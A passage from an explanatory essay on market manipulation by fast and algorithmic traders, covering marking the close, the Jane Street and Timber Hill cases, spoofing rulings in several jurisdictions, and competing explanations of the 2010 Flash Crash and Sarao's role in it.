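IMC appealed. The Dutch version of the EU's market abuse directive prohibited trades that "maintain" a price at an artificial level, but this price had lasted about a second, so the appeal court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether an artificial price had to last for some minimum time. In July 2011, in case C-445/09, the Court answered that it didn't. Other language versions used words such as "secure", and the Court reasoned that the ban would fail to protect investors' confidence if a manipulator could escape it because the artificial price produced only a single trade. Linklaters' *ECJ case on market manipulation* (2011) pointed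 out that English law already used "secure", so the question hadn't been an issue there.

### Moving a price that other contracts depend on

A trader can also avoid the round-trip problem by selling at a price that its own sales won't push down. Many exchanges end the day with an auction that fills many orders at a single closing price. Suppose a firm has committed to sell 10,000 shares at the closing price. It buys 8,000 at $10.00 during the afternoon and the other 2,000 in the last two seconds, which lifts the price to $10.05. It then sells all 10,000 at $10.05 and makes $450. If its last purchases hadn't moved the price, it would have made nothing. Traders call this marking the close. Unlike momentum ignition, it works even if no one else follows the price move.

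In October 2014, the SEC brought what it described as the first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, Athena Capital Research. According to SEC (2014), Athena used a program code-named Gravy to make rapid trades in the last two seconds of almost every trading day for six months, manipulating the closing prices of thousands of NASDAQ stocks. Fox Business' *SEC Charges High-frequency Trading Firm For Orders At End Of The Day* (2014) dates the trading to June through December 2009 and reports that it made up more than 70% of NASDAQ volume in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close. Athena called this "owning the game" in internal emails, according to ThinkAdvisor (2014). The firm settled for $1 million without admitting or denying the findings (Mondaq, *SEC Brings First Enforcement Action for Market Manipulation Through High Frequency Trading*).

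A much larger case in India is still unresolved. In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, accused the New York trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, SEBI alleged that the firm bought large quantities of the index's shares and futures to hold the index up while building option positions that would gain if the index fell. Such options are cheaper while the index is high. If the allegation is right, Jane Street could accept losses on the shares because it made more on the options.

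According to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026), SEBI said that Jane Street had manipulated the market on 21 option expiry days between January 2023 and May 2025. From January 2023 to March 2025, the firm made ₹444 billion on index options and lost ₹77 billion on shares and futures, a net profit of ₹367 billion (about $4.3 billion). SEBI considered ₹48.4 billion (about $567 million) of its gains unlawful. These totals fit the allegation but don't establish manipulation on their own, because a firm that trades options and hedges them with shares will often gain on one and lose on the other.

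SEBI issued the order, which barred Jane Street from Indian markets, before hearing from the firm. It lifted the ban once the firm had deposited the ₹48.4 billion. Republic Business's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025) reported that the firm had still chosen not to resume trading in India.

Jane Street denies the charge, and did so again before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). It points to reviews from late 2024 by the National Stock Exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department, which both reportedly found no evidence that its trades had moved the index to benefit its options and advised SEBI not to pursue the matter. The reviews support Jane Street's case, but by its own account they covered only 16 and 17 months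 of the 27 in SEBI's order. Jane Street believes SEBI opened a new investigation after a complaint from a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates.

In the tribunal case, Jane Street is seeking SEBI's correspondence with the exchange and detailed records of the trades, including who was on the other side. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street 'manipulation' case on 21 October* reports SEBI's answer that it only has to share what it relied on and that the counterparties are irrelevant. SEBI hasn't accused Jane Street of colluding with the counterparties, but their identities could help show whether other traders followed the firm's purchases. In October 2026, the tribunal reserved its order on the request, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*, while SEBI said it was still investigating. SEBI hasn't issued a final order, and the tribunal hasn't ruled on whether manipulation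 took place.

In September 2026, SEBI accused two related Indian firms of a similar pattern of trading, in which they distorted prices with alternating futures trades to profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). The firms targeted smaller and less liquid shares, where the SEC had expected momentum ignition to do the most harm.

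### Flooding the market with messages

In quote stuffing, a firm sends and cancels orders so quickly that other traders' computers fall behind. Suppose a rival's computer can read a million messages a second, and a firm suddenly adds 20,000. The rival falls 20 milliseconds behind the market, at least 2,000 times the usual winning margin in the London races. The sender can recognise and skip its own messages, so it falls less far behind.

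Orders sent to delay price data don't need to mislead anyone, unlike a spoofer's orders, and can sit so far from the market price that they will almost never trade. The delay can make momentum ignition easier. A program reading old prices may keep buying after the price has turned. A market maker that notices the delay may withdraw its quotes, leaving fewer shares in the order book, so a small trade moves the price further. In 2010, the SEC asked whether firms' ability to send large numbers of orders to many exchanges at once had made momentum ignition a bigger problem.

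A burst of messages is weak evidence of quote stuffing by itself, because a faulty program can also produce one, as can a market maker updating quotes at many prices during a volatile minute.

### Why nobody knows how common it is

Brogaard and colleagues could count likely spoofing attempts in Canada because spoofing leaves an unusual sequence of orders in the data. Momentum ignition, by contrast, can look like ordinary short-term trading, in which a trader buys and then sells at a higher price.

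Suppose the records show that a firm bought 1,000 shares, others then bought, the price rose by 16 cents, and the firm sold. The firm may have set off the other buyers, but it may also have reacted to the same news slightly sooner, followed a trend that had already begun, or detected a large buyer and traded ahead of it. These cases differ in why the firm expected the price to rise, but its orders could be identical in all of them.

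European rules partly avoid the problem of proving intent by looking mainly at a trade's effect. Norges Høyesterett (2012), Norway's Supreme Court, explained in a case about two day traders that lawmakers had expected intent to be hard to prove. Focusing on effect makes individual cases easier to bring, but it doesn't help much with counting how often momentum ignition happens, since lawful trades also move prices.

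Researchers could try to measure momentum ignition by counting sharp price moves that quickly reverse, but the count would include overreactions to news and the temporary impact of ordinary large orders. It would also miss failed attempts, in which nobody followed and the price barely moved. In 2010 the SEC asked whether any "objective indicia" could reliably identify the harmful strategies.

Enforcement cases can't show how common momentum ignition is, because they come from firms whose conduct was unusually easy to recognise. A seller hoping for a good price has no reason to first place a hidden bid 10% below the market, so IMC's orders make little sense unless it was aiming at ABN AMRO's stop-loss order. Athena traded at the same moment almost every day and discussed it in emails. A firm that ignited price moves only occasionally, at irregular times and in a heavily traded share, would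 leave records much like a trend follower's.

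## Where prediction ends and manipulation begins

Two day traders each found a flaw in another firm's trading program, learned to predict how it would react to their orders, and used this to make it buy high and sell low. Nobody disputed these facts when the case reached Norway's Supreme Court, so the judges only had to decide whether the traders had committed a crime. On May 2, 2012, the court acquitted them by three votes to two.

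### How the traders moved Timber Hill's prices

Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, ran a market-making program on the Oslo exchange that quoted a bid and an ask for most of the day in several thinly traded shares. Two traders who didn't know each other both noticed that the program raised its quotes whenever somebody bought from it, however few shares they took.

They exploited this in three phases. A trader first bought a large block of shares at the program's ask, and the confirmation showed that Timber Hill was the seller. The trader then bought a few shares at a time, and after each purchase the program cancelled the rest of its offer and quoted higher prices. Once the program's bid was far enough above what the trader had paid, the trader sold the whole block back to it. The program lowered its quotes during these sales, so the last shares sold for less than the first. The traders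 also did the reverse, selling first, pushing the price down and then buying back.

In an example with invented numbers, the program offers 1,000 shares at 100 kroner and bids 99 kroner for up to 500 shares at a time. It raises both quotes by half a krone each time someone buys from it and lowers them by half a krone each time someone sells to it.

| Trade with the program | Price in kroner | Program's bid afterward | Program's ask afterward |
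|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares | 100.00 | 99.50 | 100.50 |
| Buy 10 shares, six times | 100.50 rising to 103.00 | 102.50 | 103.50 |
| Sell 500 shares | 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |
| Sell 500 shares | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Sell the last 60 shares | 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |

The trader pays 106,105 kroner and receives 108,340, a profit of 2,235 kroner before brokerage fees. Without the six small purchases, the trader would have sold the 1,000 shares at 99.50 and 99.00 and lost 750 kroner. Each small purchase raises the selling price of the whole block by half a krone, and two of them are enough to make the trade profitable. The program's response wasn't proportional to size, the kind of flaw Huberman and Stanzl had warned about. A purchase of 10 shares moved the price as much as a purchase of 1,000.

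The method worked only in shares that few other people were trading. The traders also had to finish quickly, often within a few minutes, before somebody else's order broke the pattern.

Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances between November 2007 and March 2008, and the other with 30 between January and March 2008. Most were profitable, and gross gains came to 243,000 kroner for the first trader and 156,442 for the second. The trades repeatedly set off automatic alarms at the Oslo exchange, and on March 14, 2008, the exchange halted trading in one of the shares, Odfjell B, because it had become so volatile. An Oslo court convicted both men in 2010, gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days, and ordered them to give up 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them the next year, and the prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court.

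### Why the majority acquitted

The Norwegian ban, which implemented the EU's market abuse directive, covered trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that secure a price at an abnormal or artificial level. All five judges agreed that the two traders had done both. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, accepted that much lawful trading aims only to profit from short-term price swings. But these traders made their small purchases to create a swing, rather than hoping for one as an ordinary speculator does. She considered the resulting price artificial because it came from the program's automatic response and not from ordinary supply and demand. The ban applied even though the trades were real and the traders sometimes lost money on them.

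The ban's wording also covers conduct that nobody wants to punish. A fund that splits up a large order to hide it gives a misleading signal about how much it wants to buy. A well-known investor may buy a share expecting admirers to copy the purchase, planning from the start to sell to them at a higher price. Webster thought neither should be punished, provided the investor did nothing else to mislead people.

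The written exception to the ban didn't help the traders, because it applied only to practices approved by the Norwegian regulator, which hadn't approved this one. The majority held that there was also an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers hadn't meant to punish. To decide whether it applied, they looked mainly at how people in the market regarded the conduct and how much harm it had done or could have done.

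The traders clearly meant to manipulate the price and had no respectable reason for doing so, and the regulations listed a price change that soon reverses as a warning sign. But two court-appointed experts and other market professionals said that traders generally accepted this kind of conduct. The majority noted that the men had dealt openly and given no false information. They had also done little harm, because they usually bought fewer shares than Timber Hill was offering, and buying all of them might have led other traders to conclude that the price was too low. Timber Hill had since stopped moving its price after every trade, so the men had helped to remove a defect from the market.

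Webster also had misgivings about using criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a pattern that a firm had programmed in advance. A firm might reasonably choose a cheap program and accept that others will sometimes exploit it, because a better one would cost more than the losses. She wrote that she had reached her conclusion with doubt.

The argument from openness looks weak. As Webster herself noted, others in the market could see only that the orders came through the same broker, not that one person was behind them. Her point about adapting to a program is more persuasive, but it could excuse too much. IMC also adapted to a programmed pattern when it set off ABN AMRO's stop-loss order, and the Dutch regulator fined the firm.

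### The dissent

Judge Tønder, joined by Judge Tjomsland, would have convicted. Lawmakers had discussed some lawful ways of influencing a price, such as a company buying back its own shares. All of them had a purpose beyond profiting from the price change, which the two traders lacked. If they had merely wanted to expose a flaw, Tønder wrote, they could have told the regulator and asked whether they could keep using it.

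He also rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad trader, because a person who loses money on every trade soon changes tactics, while a program carries on until somebody responsible for it notices. That had allowed the men to create false prices for months. He noted that the head of derivatives at the Norwegian bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, because swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's own products. He gave little weight to the experts' view that the market accepted the conduct, since the regulator hadn't accepted it. He warned that Norway had agreed to common European rules and couldn't make its own more lenient.

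The disagreement is partly about who should pay for a badly designed program. Timber Hill was a professional firm that could fix its program, and it had more reason to do so if others were free to exploit it. But other people who wanted to trade Odfjell shares when the exchange halted trading had no control over Timber Hill's program.

### How other authorities draw the line

British regulators took a stricter view of similar conduct. In 2017 the Financial Conduct Authority fined Paul Walter, a bond trader at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, £60,090. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2017), he knew that some dealers used programs that followed the best bid and offer for Dutch government bonds. When he wanted to sell, he posted the best bid, waited for the others to raise theirs, sold to them and cancelled his bid. On July 3, 2014, for example, the best bid for one bond was €143.170. Walter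 bid €143.202, and another firm raised its bid from €143.167 to €143.199. About a second later, he sold that firm €5 million of the bonds at its new price. He did this 11 times, and once in reverse to buy bonds, for a total profit of €22,000.

The FCA found, in nearly the same words as the Norwegian ban, that Walter's quotes had given a false impression of supply and demand and secured an artificial price. It accepted that he hadn't intended to commit market abuse but thought he should have realised he was. The cases differ in ways that could explain their different outcomes. Walter posted bids when he wanted to sell, had 20 years' experience, and carried on after the trading platform had raised concerns. He also faced a regulator's fine, whereas the Norwegians faced a criminal conviction.

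Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which replaced the old directive, still focuses on effects. It covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals, whether or not the trader meant to mislead anyone. In *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez* (2022), the FCA considered Article 12 equivalent to the rule it had applied to Walter.

Norway now applies Article 12 too, and traders there can still be fined for tiny trades despite the acquittal. In March 2024 the regulator fined someone 100,000 kroner in its first decision on tiny trades that move the price (Finanstilsynet, *Nye avgjørelser markedsmanipulasjonssaker 2024*, 2024). The regulator searched its records for purchases worth less than 250 kroner that had moved a price by at least 1% or 3%. A trader's state of mind can still affect the penalty. In another case, a customer kept making such purchases after a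 broker had questioned them (Finansdepartementet, 2025). The regulator concluded that the customer had thought the purchases were likely to mislead and had therefore broken the rule intentionally.

The US ban on spoofing depends on an intent to cancel, so it wouldn't cover the Norwegian traders, whose small purchases were meant to go through. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's rules, reproduced in *Artificial Intent* (Starkweather and Nelken, 2019), go further. They require traders to enter every order for the purpose of making a genuine trade, and forbid messages intended to mislead others. A purchase of 10 shares made only to raise someone else's bid might well break them.

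Ontario's law lies between the European and American approaches. It forbids conduct that a person "knew or ought reasonably to have known" would create a misleading appearance of trading or an artificial price. The Capital Markets Tribunal's *Reasons and Decision* (2026) applied this standard in July to Oasis World Trading, an Ontario firm that gave more than 600 traders in China access to Canadian and Australian markets. The traders entered their orders by hand. The province's regulator alleged 643 instances of spoofing, in which somebody at Oasis improved the best price, somebody traded on the other side, and the first order was cancelled.

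The tribunal accepted 568 of them. The same person placed both orders in 356 of these, and traders from a single office did so in the other 212. No one had confessed, but the tribunal inferred from the repeated pattern that the traders never wanted their first orders to trade. It held Oasis and its two directors responsible because they should have known. In 2015, Oasis had settled allegations about its supervision of traders, and one director had written to a trading office that orders "MUST have the intention of being filled".

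But the tribunal considered more than the effects of the trading. The regulator had argued that an order could be manipulative even if the trader wanted it to trade and later cancelled it for a good reason. The tribunal disagreed, because such an order reflects real supply or demand. It also cleared Oasis over 10,511 trades in which the firm was both buyer and seller. These had created a misleading appearance of trading, but Oasis had reasonably relied on its broker to keep them out of the public record. The tribunal has not yet decided on sanctions.

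### Testing the possible lines

Deception seems a natural line between prediction and manipulation, although funds also mislead others when they hide large orders or randomise their trades so that rivals can't read them. In *The Law and Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, McNamara (2016) argues that fairness, including freedom from misrepresentation, is a better guide than cost-benefit analysis to which fast trading is acceptable. He calls spoofing and momentum ignition high-tech versions of traditional manipulation.

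One could narrow the idea to orders that go in the opposite direction from the trade the trader wants to make. A fund that hides a purchase of 72,000 shares by buying 200 at a time is still buying, whereas Walter bid when he wanted to sell, and the Norwegians bought 10 shares so that they could sell 1,000 at a higher price. This version separates the fund from the manipulators, but it would also include the well-known investor who buys in order to sell to admirers. It would include some pinging too, since a firm may sell 100 shares to find a hidden buyer and then buy ahead of that buyer. Unlike Walter, though, that firm wants to learn what the other trader is doing, not change it.

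Harm alone is a poor guide to where manipulation begins. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races between fast firms are worth billions of dollars a year, and these races are generally lawful. But the two Norwegians faced criminal charges after making about 400,000 kroner between them. Harm may be more useful for deciding which breaches deserve punishment, which is how the majority in the Norwegian case used it.

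Some defendants argue that they took real risks, and the committee behind Norway's earlier securities law thought that a trade with genuine business risk would seldom be manipulation. But a manipulator can usually take some risk and still expect a profit. Anybody could have traded with Walter's bid before he cancelled it, and twice somebody did. He had kept the bid to €2 million, the smallest size allowed, in case that happened. Spoofers run the same risk with their large orders, and IMC had to sell real shares to push the price down.

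Breach of duty already separates front running from order anticipation. Judges could use the same test for manipulation without guessing at motives, but it would clear nearly every manipulator described so far. Walter owed no special duty to the firms whose programs followed his bids, and the Norwegians owed none to Timber Hill.

The trader's intent comes closest to matching how people judge these cases. The Norwegian judges all saw a difference between hoping for a price move and trading to cause one. A useful test is whether the order would still have made sense if nobody had reacted to it. A fund splitting up a large order passes because it wants no reaction. The six small purchases in the invented example fail because they would have lost money unless Timber Hill's program moved its bid. But the well-known investor's trade also depended on a reaction, so a court using this test would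 still need at least one exception.

### When nobody intended it

Courts can find intent in a program's design, as they did in Coscia's case. Starkweather and Nelken explain why this may not work for programs that learn from data. Anyone who can read a rule-based program's instructions can see what it will do in a given situation. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and even its designers may not be able to explain a particular decision.

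Starkweather and Nelken describe a team that builds a trading model which starts to spoof, although nobody designed it to. It might learn that its small sales go through at better prices when it places large bids and then cancels them. Under the US ban on spoofing, prosecutors would have to find somebody who intended to cancel those bids, and perhaps nobody did. They also imagine two programs that learn to cooperate, so that neither program's orders look like spoofing on their own.

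Regulators would find this easier under Article 12, because the orders would be misleading regardless of intent. The Walter case suggests that carelessness can be enough for a fine. But a rule based only on effects also covers programs that move prices for innocent reasons, so regulators or judges would have to rely on exceptions like the one the Norwegian majority applied.

Under the Ontario standard, a court would ask what the firm should have noticed. If a firm's records show that its program nearly always cancels its large orders just after trading on the other side, or if its broker has complained, the firm can't easily claim ignorance. This is probably the most workable approach, because a court can use records and warnings without having to interpret the network. But the tribunal found spoofing only after inferring that human traders hadn't wanted their orders to trade, and it has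 not had to decide what not wanting an order to trade would mean for a program. Oasis also escaped liability for the 10,511 trades by showing that it had reasonably relied on its broker. A firm that rents a learning program might argue that it reasonably relied on its supplier, and the supplier could respond that it never saw the trades.

### The programmer who wrote the tool

American prosecutors have already tried to hold a supplier responsible. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote trading software for the London spoofer Navinder Sarao. According to Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019), one function kept Sarao's large orders at the back of the queue, where they were least likely to trade. This made it easier for him to cancel them once his smaller orders on the other side had traded. Sarao paid $24,200 for the software and made more than $1 million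 from spoofing with it.

Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with helping Sarao to spoof. Sarao testified for the government under a plea deal but denied that they had agreed to spoof, according to FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of spoofing secures partial acquittal*. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement. On the other charges, the jury had to decide whether Thakkar knew what Sarao would do with the software. Prosecutors pointed out that Thakkar called himself an expert in trading technology and worked closely with Sarao to refine it. Thakkar replied that a programmer shouldn't be criminally responsible for a customer's trading. The jury deadlocked ten to two in his favour, and prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports.

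An order that always goes to the back of the queue is of little use to somebody who wants to trade, so the design was evidence of the software's purpose. Jurors might have found the case easier if they had only needed to decide whether an expert should have guessed that purpose. Engineers who write the training code for a learning program may know much less than Thakkar did about the orders it will place, and prosecutors would find it even harder to prove what those engineers knew.

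## Market crashes and the part exploitation played in them

Sarao is best known for his connection to the Flash Crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. US share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes, with no news to explain it, and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. Prosecutors linked his spoofing to the crash five years later. By then, economists had proposed several other explanations, most of which didn't involve exploitation.

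Exploitation caused a crash if prices wouldn't have collapsed without it. It amplified a crash if prices would have collapsed anyway, but by less. It merely accompanied a crash if exploiters profited from the fall without changing its size. The predator in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example amplified a fall that the other trader's distress had caused.

Researchers have to infer from order and trade records how a real crash would have gone without predatory trading. In a model, an economist can remove the predator and recalculate the price, but a real crash happens only once, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that researchers can't see the instructions of the programs that were running.

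### May 6, 2010, minute by minute

Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the two US market regulators, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, in September 2010. The agencies' commissioners expressed no view on its conclusions.

Investors were already worried that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. The value of waiting orders to buy the E-mini, the S&P 500 futures contract that Clark-Joseph studied, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its stock holdings against a further fall. The staff didn't name the fund manager, but officials identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Flash Crash report released*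 (2010).

| Time (p.m., New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling. High-frequency firms, other market makers and arbitrageurs buy most of the first contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency firms, which had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price falls another 1.7%. |
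| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts remain in waiting buy orders, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover. |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes. |
| 3:00 | Most individual shares are trading close to their earlier prices again. |

The fund had sold a similar number of contracts before, using several algorithms and some manual trading, and the first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell. On May 6 its program sold the whole amount in 20 minutes. The program followed the *Q* = *η* × *V* rule, with *η* set to 9% and *V* the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time.

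Selling in proportion to trading volume works well when high volume means that many people want to buy. But much of the volume on May 6 came from high-frequency firms passing the same contracts back and forth, which the staff called a "hot potato" effect. Those firms traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, and at a rate of 9% the fund would sell another 2,430 in response, although the firms' net purchases were only about 200.

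The five-second pause came from a Chicago Mercantile Exchange safeguard that stops trading when waiting stop-loss orders would otherwise move the E-mini more than six index points at once. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new price by auction. CME Group, which owns the exchange, told lawmakers that the futures stopped falling at that moment while shares kept falling, and credited the pause with helping the recovery.

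There was a second crisis in shares. Many firms' programs had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Staff told investigators that they worried about faulty data, breaching their own risk limits, being left with unwanted positions if exchanges later cancelled trades, and some catastrophe they hadn't yet heard of. Some firms widened their spreads and many withdrew. Falling prices triggered individual investors' stop-loss orders when there were few buyers.

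Some market makers that had to quote at all times had left "stub quotes", bids and asks so far from the market that nobody expected them to trade, but on May 6 they did. Aldrich and colleagues give the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Still, more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 were within 10% of their 2:40 price.

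### Four explanations

The CFTC and SEC staff attributed the crash to the size and speed of the fund's sale in a market that was already thin. Responding to their findings in *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) agreed that "there was no one culprit". The fund's contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. It sold only about 35,000 of them before the pause and the other 40,000 while the price was rising, so heavy selling alone doesn't explain the fall, which also depended on the number of buyers.

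The official explanation doesn't require anyone to have exploited the fund. A program that sells more whenever volume rises is easy to exploit in principle. Two rivals could trade back and forth to inflate the volume, wait for the program to speed up, and buy from it at lower prices. The hot-potato trading would have had a similar effect on the fund's program, but the staff thought the firms were trying to get rid of contracts they didn't want to hold.

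Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined what the fast firms did, using records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that traded heavily but kept small positions. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the others as market makers. Over the four days, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, long or short, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Neither group could have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts, and neither had ever tried to take on that many.

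Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in these accounts' positions with changes in the price, second by second. The relationship changed for the market makers during the crash, but for the high-frequency traders it was almost the same as on the previous days, though their share of volume fell from 34% to 29%.

The 16 accounts' usual trading appears to have included exploitation. They did 58% of the buying in the last 100 contracts traded at the best ask before it rose, compared with 34% of all buying at the ask. In the first 100 contracts at the new price, they did only 15%. They sold just before falls in much the same way. Kirilenko and colleagues consider this consistent with the sniping of stale quotes, although their data can't confirm it because they left out cancelled and unfilled orders. The pattern was similar on May 6.

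In the published version, Kirilenko and colleagues claim only that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern didn't change, which could be read as clearing them. In a 2014 draft, they had written that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of everybody else. Both statements can be true, since taking the last few bids at each price may do little damage on a quiet day and more on a day when buyers are scarce. But the high-frequency firms sold only 2,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, while long-term sellers sold 80,000, net of their purchases, between 2:32 and 2:45. If the fast firms' selling amplified the crash, it probably did so through its timing rather than its size.

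A third explanation starts hours earlier, with the market makers' fear of losing money to better-informed traders. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) measured how one-sided trading had become. Their method splits trading into buckets of equal volume, and for each one calculates

|*sales* − *purchases*| / *volume*,

where sales are trades started by a seller and purchases are trades started by a buyer. Averaging this over recent buckets gives a measure they call VPIN. A bucket of 10,000 contracts with 6,500 sales and 3,500 purchases would score 0.3, and a perfectly balanced one would score 0. When the measure is high, a market maker is mostly buying from people who want to sell, some of whom may know something, and it has good reason to quote less or stop.

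Easley and colleagues found abnormally high values of VPIN, a measure of one-sided trading, in the hours before the Flash Crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, finding that the measure reached its record only after the crash and that most of its power to forecast volatility came from its mechanical link to trading volume. Even if Easley and colleagues are right, one-sided trading isn't evidence of exploitation, since it may have reflected investors' worries about Greece.

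The last explanation concerns the links between markets. A large seller of E-minis in Chicago normally reaches buyers in New York as well, through arbitrageurs. If the sale pushes the futures half a percent below SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500, an arbitrageur buys the futures and sells SPY. The buyer of those SPY shares in effect absorbs part of the original sale. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can sell only to the buyers in Chicago.

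Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that, seconds before the steepest fall, prices for the same share on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart, as did the prices of the E-mini and SPY (Menkveld 2017, *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*). Prices also drifted apart in the 31 shares in the index that crashed hardest. According to Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge), the shares whose connections failed first were also the first to crash. At the worst point, someone could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than SPY shares were selling for. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the broken connection cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of its sale.

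The published paper, *The Flash Crash*, calls its evidence "suggestive." It places the breakdown between the E-mini and SPY at about 2:44:27, when the futures had already been falling steeply for more than three minutes. The breakdown could therefore account for the final plunge, but not for most of the first 3% of the fall.

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether the connection between the two markets had failed. On an ordinary day, quotes for SPY on NASDAQ began to change 7 to 8 milliseconds after a price change in Chicago. The quotes kept responding this way until the pause, so the connection still worked after arbitrage had failed. After the pause the quotes stopped responding, and they did not respond normally again until about 2:55. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs had bought so many futures and sold so many shares that they reached their position limits. They doubt that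 the five-second pause was wholly beneficial, because prices in the two markets were furthest apart after it.

Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of some SPY trades reached the public data feed with increasing delays during the crash. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the feed started to label the trades as late. Traders who distrusted the data might have stopped quoting and then returned, or the rush of trading might have slowed the reports. They consider this finding preliminary.

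These explanations are mostly compatible. A large sale could have reached market makers who were already cautious, and orders could then have failed to reach buyers in other markets. Exploitation is well documented only in the fast firms' trading, where it looked the same as on days without a crash.

### The case against Sarao

In its 2015 complaint, the CFTC alleged that Sarao's layering program ran continuously for more than two hours before the price collapsed and put close to $200 million of pressure on the price. It alleged that his conduct contributed to the conditions behind the crash, and that he had made over $40 million trading the E-mini since April 2010. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. He agreed to pay more than $38 million, and in 2020 a judge sentenced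 him to time served and a year's home confinement.

His admissions leave no doubt that he was spoofing on the day. The CFTC found that he used the program for more than four hours and 25 minutes on May 6. The program changed its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and a little over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all the sell orders waiting in the book. By Tao and colleagues' argument, a share that large should have made programs that read several price levels expect a fall.

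Sarao cancelled these orders at 2:40, a minute before the steep fall began. If the fake sell orders were holding the price down, cancelling them should have helped it, which weakens the case against him. But the timing doesn't settle the matter, because he had also placed other spoofing orders that day, and buyers who had already left wouldn't necessarily have come straight back.

The size of Sarao's orders is harder to reconcile with the government's theory. At the price the fund was getting, they amounted to about 3,100 to 3,700 contracts, while the fund sold 75,000. Hardly any of Sarao's orders traded, so they could move the price only by influencing other traders.

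Aldrich and colleagues measured how much Navinder Sarao's spoof orders affected prices. His program typically placed 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh price levels above the market, or 2,400 in all. Using 34 days of complete E-mini order books, they estimated that an imbalance of that size lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds. The price fell about 500 basis points in the 2010 flash crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. Over two minutes, and allowing for other trading, the estimated effect was still no more than about 0.02 basis points.

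Prosecutors relied on an analysis by the economist Terrence Hendershott, who found that imbalances deep in the order book predicted prices. The comparable estimate by Aldrich and colleagues was similar in size and direction but was not statistically significant. For the price levels Sarao used, their result was significant only when they included May 6 itself. That could happen if his program was very active on a day when prices crashed for other reasons.

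In the half hour before the crash, the order book was weighted much more heavily toward sell orders than on a typical day. Similar imbalances on several days in late April and early May did not lead to a crash. Their timing fits the government's account of Sarao's activity, since his program was also running in late April.

These arguments have limits. An average over 34 days, most of them calm, may understate the effect on a day when buyers were already nervous. A five-second test can't detect buyers gradually giving up over four hours. Fabre and Challet found that even orders some way from the best price had a little influence in cryptocurrency markets, and some E-mini programs may have tracked those deeper orders closely. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody could disprove afterward that such programs drove out other traders. They add that any of millions of orders that day might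 have set off the crash, and that Sarao couldn't have foreseen that his would.

Navinder Sarao's guilty plea doesn't settle whether he caused the 2010 Flash Crash, because the charge of spoofing required proof only that he intended to cancel his orders. He certainly exploited other traders in the hours before the crash and may have made it slightly worse, but he is very unlikely to have caused it. If one trader working with a few thousand contracts could cause a crash like this, the market would be alarmingly fragile, as Aldrich and colleagues note.

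### August 2007 and the funds that held the same shares

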